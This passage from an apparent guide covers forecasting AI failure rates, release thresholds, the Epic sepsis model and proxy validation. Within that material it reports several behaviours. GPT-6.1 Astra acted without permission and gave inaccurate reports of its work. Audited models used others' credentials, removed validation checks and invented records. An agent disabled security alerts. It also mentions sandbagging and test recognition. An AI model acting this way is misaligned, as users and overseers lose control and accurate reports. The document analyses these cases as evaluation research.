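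A small release can settle the question with far fewer failures than a full release. If a random 1% of users get the new model for a week, they will have about 500,000 conversations. About 50 of these will be failures if the rate is 10 per 100,000, and about 100 if it is 20. The limit corresponds to 75 failures. In either case, the chance that the count falls on the wrong side of 75 is below 1% if the graders find every failure and failures are independent. A full release would produce 5,000 to 10,000 failures in the first week.

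### The case for a fixed pass mark

A static threshold avoids most of these calculations, and its simplicity is an advantage. Suppose the launch is next Tuesday, the forecast failure rate is 16, and the limit is 15. Someone will point out that the grader is strict, that the true rate could be as low as 8, and that a competitor's model is worse. All of this may be true, but nobody would have raised it if the forecast had been 14. If the limit was fixed in advance, someone has to overrule it openly to make an exception.

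Outsiders can also check a fixed pass mark by repeating the test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A regulator making that decision would need a rule that different inspectors apply in the same way, and a minimum score on a fixed test is the simplest such rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) notes that the EU's AI Act already gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and classifying general-purpose models, but its review of about 110 studies warns against trusting benchmarks too much.

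However, a threshold can't catch a failure that its test doesn't measure. OpenAI could have used its discretion to delay the sycophantic GPT-4o update and didn't, but a strict pass mark on its existing tests would also have let the update through.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. When the score passes a cut-off, the software alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

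*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an external validation of this first version. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. These results were worse than earlier reports had suggested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that ranking accuracy varied from 47% to 83% across several external validations. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from results elsewhere how well the model would work on its own patients.

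Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have given them no new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that can be tuned to each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it beat the first version at every site. In its own tests, Epic had measured the new version's ranking accuracy at 83% to 86%, a reasonable guide to the 82% to 92% seen at the four sites. But no single cut-off suited all four sites, as the next table shows.

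| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off that detects 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients without sepsis | 170 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Emory's cut-off of 37 would miss more than 40% of Michigan's cases, while Michigan's cut-off of 14 would give Emory more false alarms. Local tuning probably explains part of the difference, because it gives each site a slightly different model, so the same score may mean different things at different sites. Prevalence also affects how often alarms are correct. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of false alarms, but its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

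The 60% figure also depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would mean the model detected about 42% of cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that an alarm would have added nothing.

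A release rule should specify the result a hospital wants and let the cut-off vary. A hospital might require the model to detect at least 60% of cases with no more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients without sepsis. Emory and MetroHealth could meet that rule by choosing their own cut-offs, but Michigan and Oregon couldn't. The rule is as clear as a fixed score, and hospitals can still write it down before they see any results.

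### Rules fixed in advance for each context

An AI developer can use the same compromise by setting a limit for each context of use and each class of severity, then applying one rule to all of them:

1. Release the model if forecast × error factor is within the limit.
2. Release it to a small random group if only the forecast itself is within the limit.
3. Hold it back if the forecast exceeds the limit.

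The next table applies the rule to invented figures, given per 100,000 conversations.

| Context | Limit | Forecast | Error factor | Upper estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 25 | 10 | 2 | 20 | Release |
| Health advice | 15 | 10 | 2 | 20 | Small release |
| Agent that sends emails | 5 | 6 | 5 | 30 | Hold back |

The agent has a larger error factor because nobody has much experience forecasting its failures. A more accurate forecast makes a full release easier to justify, so developers have a reason to improve their measurements.

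Before running the tests, the team should write down the definition of each failure, the contexts, the limits, the source of the error factors and the name of anyone who can approve an exception. That person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

This rule leaves more room for argument than a single pass mark. A team could divide the product into contexts until each one passes, or calculate the error factor from only its best forecasts. Fixing the contexts early and including every past forecast makes this harder but not impossible. The rule also depends on a record of past forecasts, which a new developer won't have. Such a developer could start with a cautious error factor, such as 10, and rely on small releases until it has a record.

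The second step is unsuitable for failures too harmful to allow even once, for which developers rely on capability thresholds and safeguards instead.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic use thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU law on severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset performance thresholds. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier of dangerous capability, but a score above the threshold shows only that the model may have reached it. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes what it calls "a holistic judgment".

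So the first step uses a static threshold and the second uses discretion. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, because it couldn't rule this out. It also treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompts may reveal more. But the framework doesn't include the performance levels or the weight given to each kind of evidence, so an outsider can't check whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

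Crossing a capability threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't prevent a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

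A capability threshold also gives developers an incentive to get low scores, because a model that does badly on the test faces fewer restrictions. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train models to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Someone judging a low score should ask how hard the developer tried to get a high one.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. The company also tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Exame doesn't link these decisions to test scores. Developers' policies share some commitments, such as conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations before and after deployment. But *Common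 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says each policy takes its own approach, so a model that passes under one company's policy might not pass under another's.

### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes continued without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

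The model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A developer who tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The press accounts give no scores, sample sizes or pass marks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it is honest about a broken search tool. These tests fit Jain's description, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that they were the two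 evaluations.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which seems to mean misleading users about obstacles to a task. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

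This regression matters because inaccurate reports to users were one reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have regressed less, or better safeguards may have made up for the regression. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company judges a model and its safeguards together and now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But without comparable scores for all three models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI applied a different one. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing the scores and the limits.

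### Rechecking the forecast after release

The evaluator first repeats the measurement on live conversations, using the same definitions and grader as before the release. If a new safeguard blocks some bad replies, the evaluator should count those replies separately so that they aren't treated as errors in the forecast.

The evaluator then scores the forecast separately from judging whether the product is safe enough. Suppose the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 with a range of 5 to 20, and the limit was 15. If the observed rate is 18, it falls within the forecast range, but the product is over its limit and needs fixing. If the observed rate is 4, the product is within its limit, but the forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, so the forecast for the next release needs a larger error factor.

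A test can overstate how often models will fail in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, even though one might expect them to behave better in tests. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better in it tended to do better in real use.

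The evaluator then searches for failures that nobody had listed. Besides reading complaints and incident reports, they can use AI agents as auditors, as OpenAI does. The agents change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

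Each confirmed incident should become a test of whether a fix works. For example, after a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, it applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. An evaluator could recreate that task, confirm that the failure recurs, and write versions with other instructions and alerts. In some versions, turning off a notification should be correct, because otherwise a model could pass by never changing a setting.

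Some of the new tests should stay hidden from the people who train the model. The team could use one set for daily development, run a second only before a release, and have an outside group hold a third in reserve. A large gap between scores on the first and third sets suggests that the model has been fitted to the familiar tests.

### How proxies decay

A proxy that once predicted failures well can stop doing so, even if nobody changes it. Contamination is the simplest cause. Suppose a model really fails on 20% of unseen questions but always passes those it saw in training:

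measured failure rate = (1 − share of questions seen) × 20%

The benchmark shows a failure rate of 12% if the model has seen 40% of the questions, and 6% if its successor is no better but has seen 70%.

Optimisation can make a score misleading even when nothing has leaked. Suppose a team makes ten versions of a model that all fail 5% of the time, tests each on 400 prompts and picks the best. The winner will typically show a failure rate of about 3.4%, purely by luck. Training directly on the proxy, as OpenAI did when it trained on user approval, can distort the score even more.

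Faulty test items matter more as models improve. If 10% of a benchmark's items reject correct answers, a model that fails 4% of the sound items will have a measured failure rate of 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 13.6%. If a better model halves its real failures, the measured rate falls only to 11.8%, and about 85% of those measured failures are faults in the test. A measured rate well below 10% would be suspicious, because a model can pass the faulty items only by giving wrong answers that the test accepts. Other faults can hide real failures, as when the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified passed code that maintainers would have rejected.

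A benchmark also loses value when all the leading models get similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they could barely separate the top models. Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so choosing a newer benchmark only slightly reduces this risk. For a safety test, similar scores may also mean that all the models have become safer.

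Models can also become better at recognising tests. OpenAI says that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so thezvi argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground. That is possible, but the study of warnings suggests that recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, so it is safer to conclude that the same score has become harder to interpret.

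Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing the cause of a proxy's failure from its symptoms. An evaluator can investigate each possible cause directly:

- For contamination, write new questions by the original method and see whether the model does worse on them.
- For lucky selection, rerun the winning version on a fresh sample.
- For faulty items, have experts review the items that the best models fail, along with a random sample of those they pass.
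- For test recognition, compare exam-like and ordinary versions of the same task.

### When to validate the proxy again

Any change to the model, its use or the measurement can invalidate a forecast. Repeating every test after each change would be too expensive, so the developer should decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or further training | Forecast all listed failures again and search for new ones |
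| New tool or permission | Adversarial tests and context tests with the tool, then a small release |
| New user group, language or country | Context tests and a short field test with those users |
| Changed system prompt or safeguard | Replay recent conversations with the complete product |
| New grader or revised instructions | Grade the same old sample with both versions and check both against experts |
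| Large shift in how people use the product | Recalculate the failure rate with new weights |
| Serious incident | Measure the failure in live traffic and write new tests |
| Observed rate outside the forecast range | Find the cause before using the proxy again |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has similar triggers. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the company says it will update its safety report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, if new uses or integrations materially increase risk, or after a serious incident. It will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It makes an exception when it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception avoids duplicate work, but people may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

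Old versions of a model can stay in use for years, so someone has to keep measuring them for as long as people rely on them. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### A checklist for judging someone else's proxy

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What failure should the proxy predict? | A definition that two reviewers apply in the same way | A broad word such as "safety" |
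| Failures per what? | A stated unit, such as conversations with an opportunity for failure | A percentage with no denominator |
| Has it predicted this failure before? | Forecasts for several past releases, compared with outcomes | Only a correlation with other benchmarks |
| Does it beat simpler forecasts? | A comparison with the previous failure rate and general capability | No baseline |
| Who fixed the forecast, and when? | A dated record from before the release | A forecast revised after the release |
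| Do the cases resemble real use? | A random sample of recent use, or known weights | Difficult prompts reported as if they were typical |
| How accurate is the grader? | Sensitivity and specificity on each kind of material | Agreement with a similar model |
| Does the result hold in other contexts? | Results for each planned use, with the worst retested | One overall average |
| Have real users tried the system? | A field test with the right kind of users | Only scripted or simulated users |
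| What could the test have missed? | An upper bound for rare failures and a list of untested uses | "No failures found" with no sample size |
| Could the model have learned the test? | Hidden items and a recent check with new ones | Public items used for years |
| What decision follows from the score? | A limit for each context that allows for forecast error | A pass mark chosen after seeing the score |
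| What happens after release? | A date for the recheck, named triggers and someone responsible | No plan to compare the forecast with the outcome |
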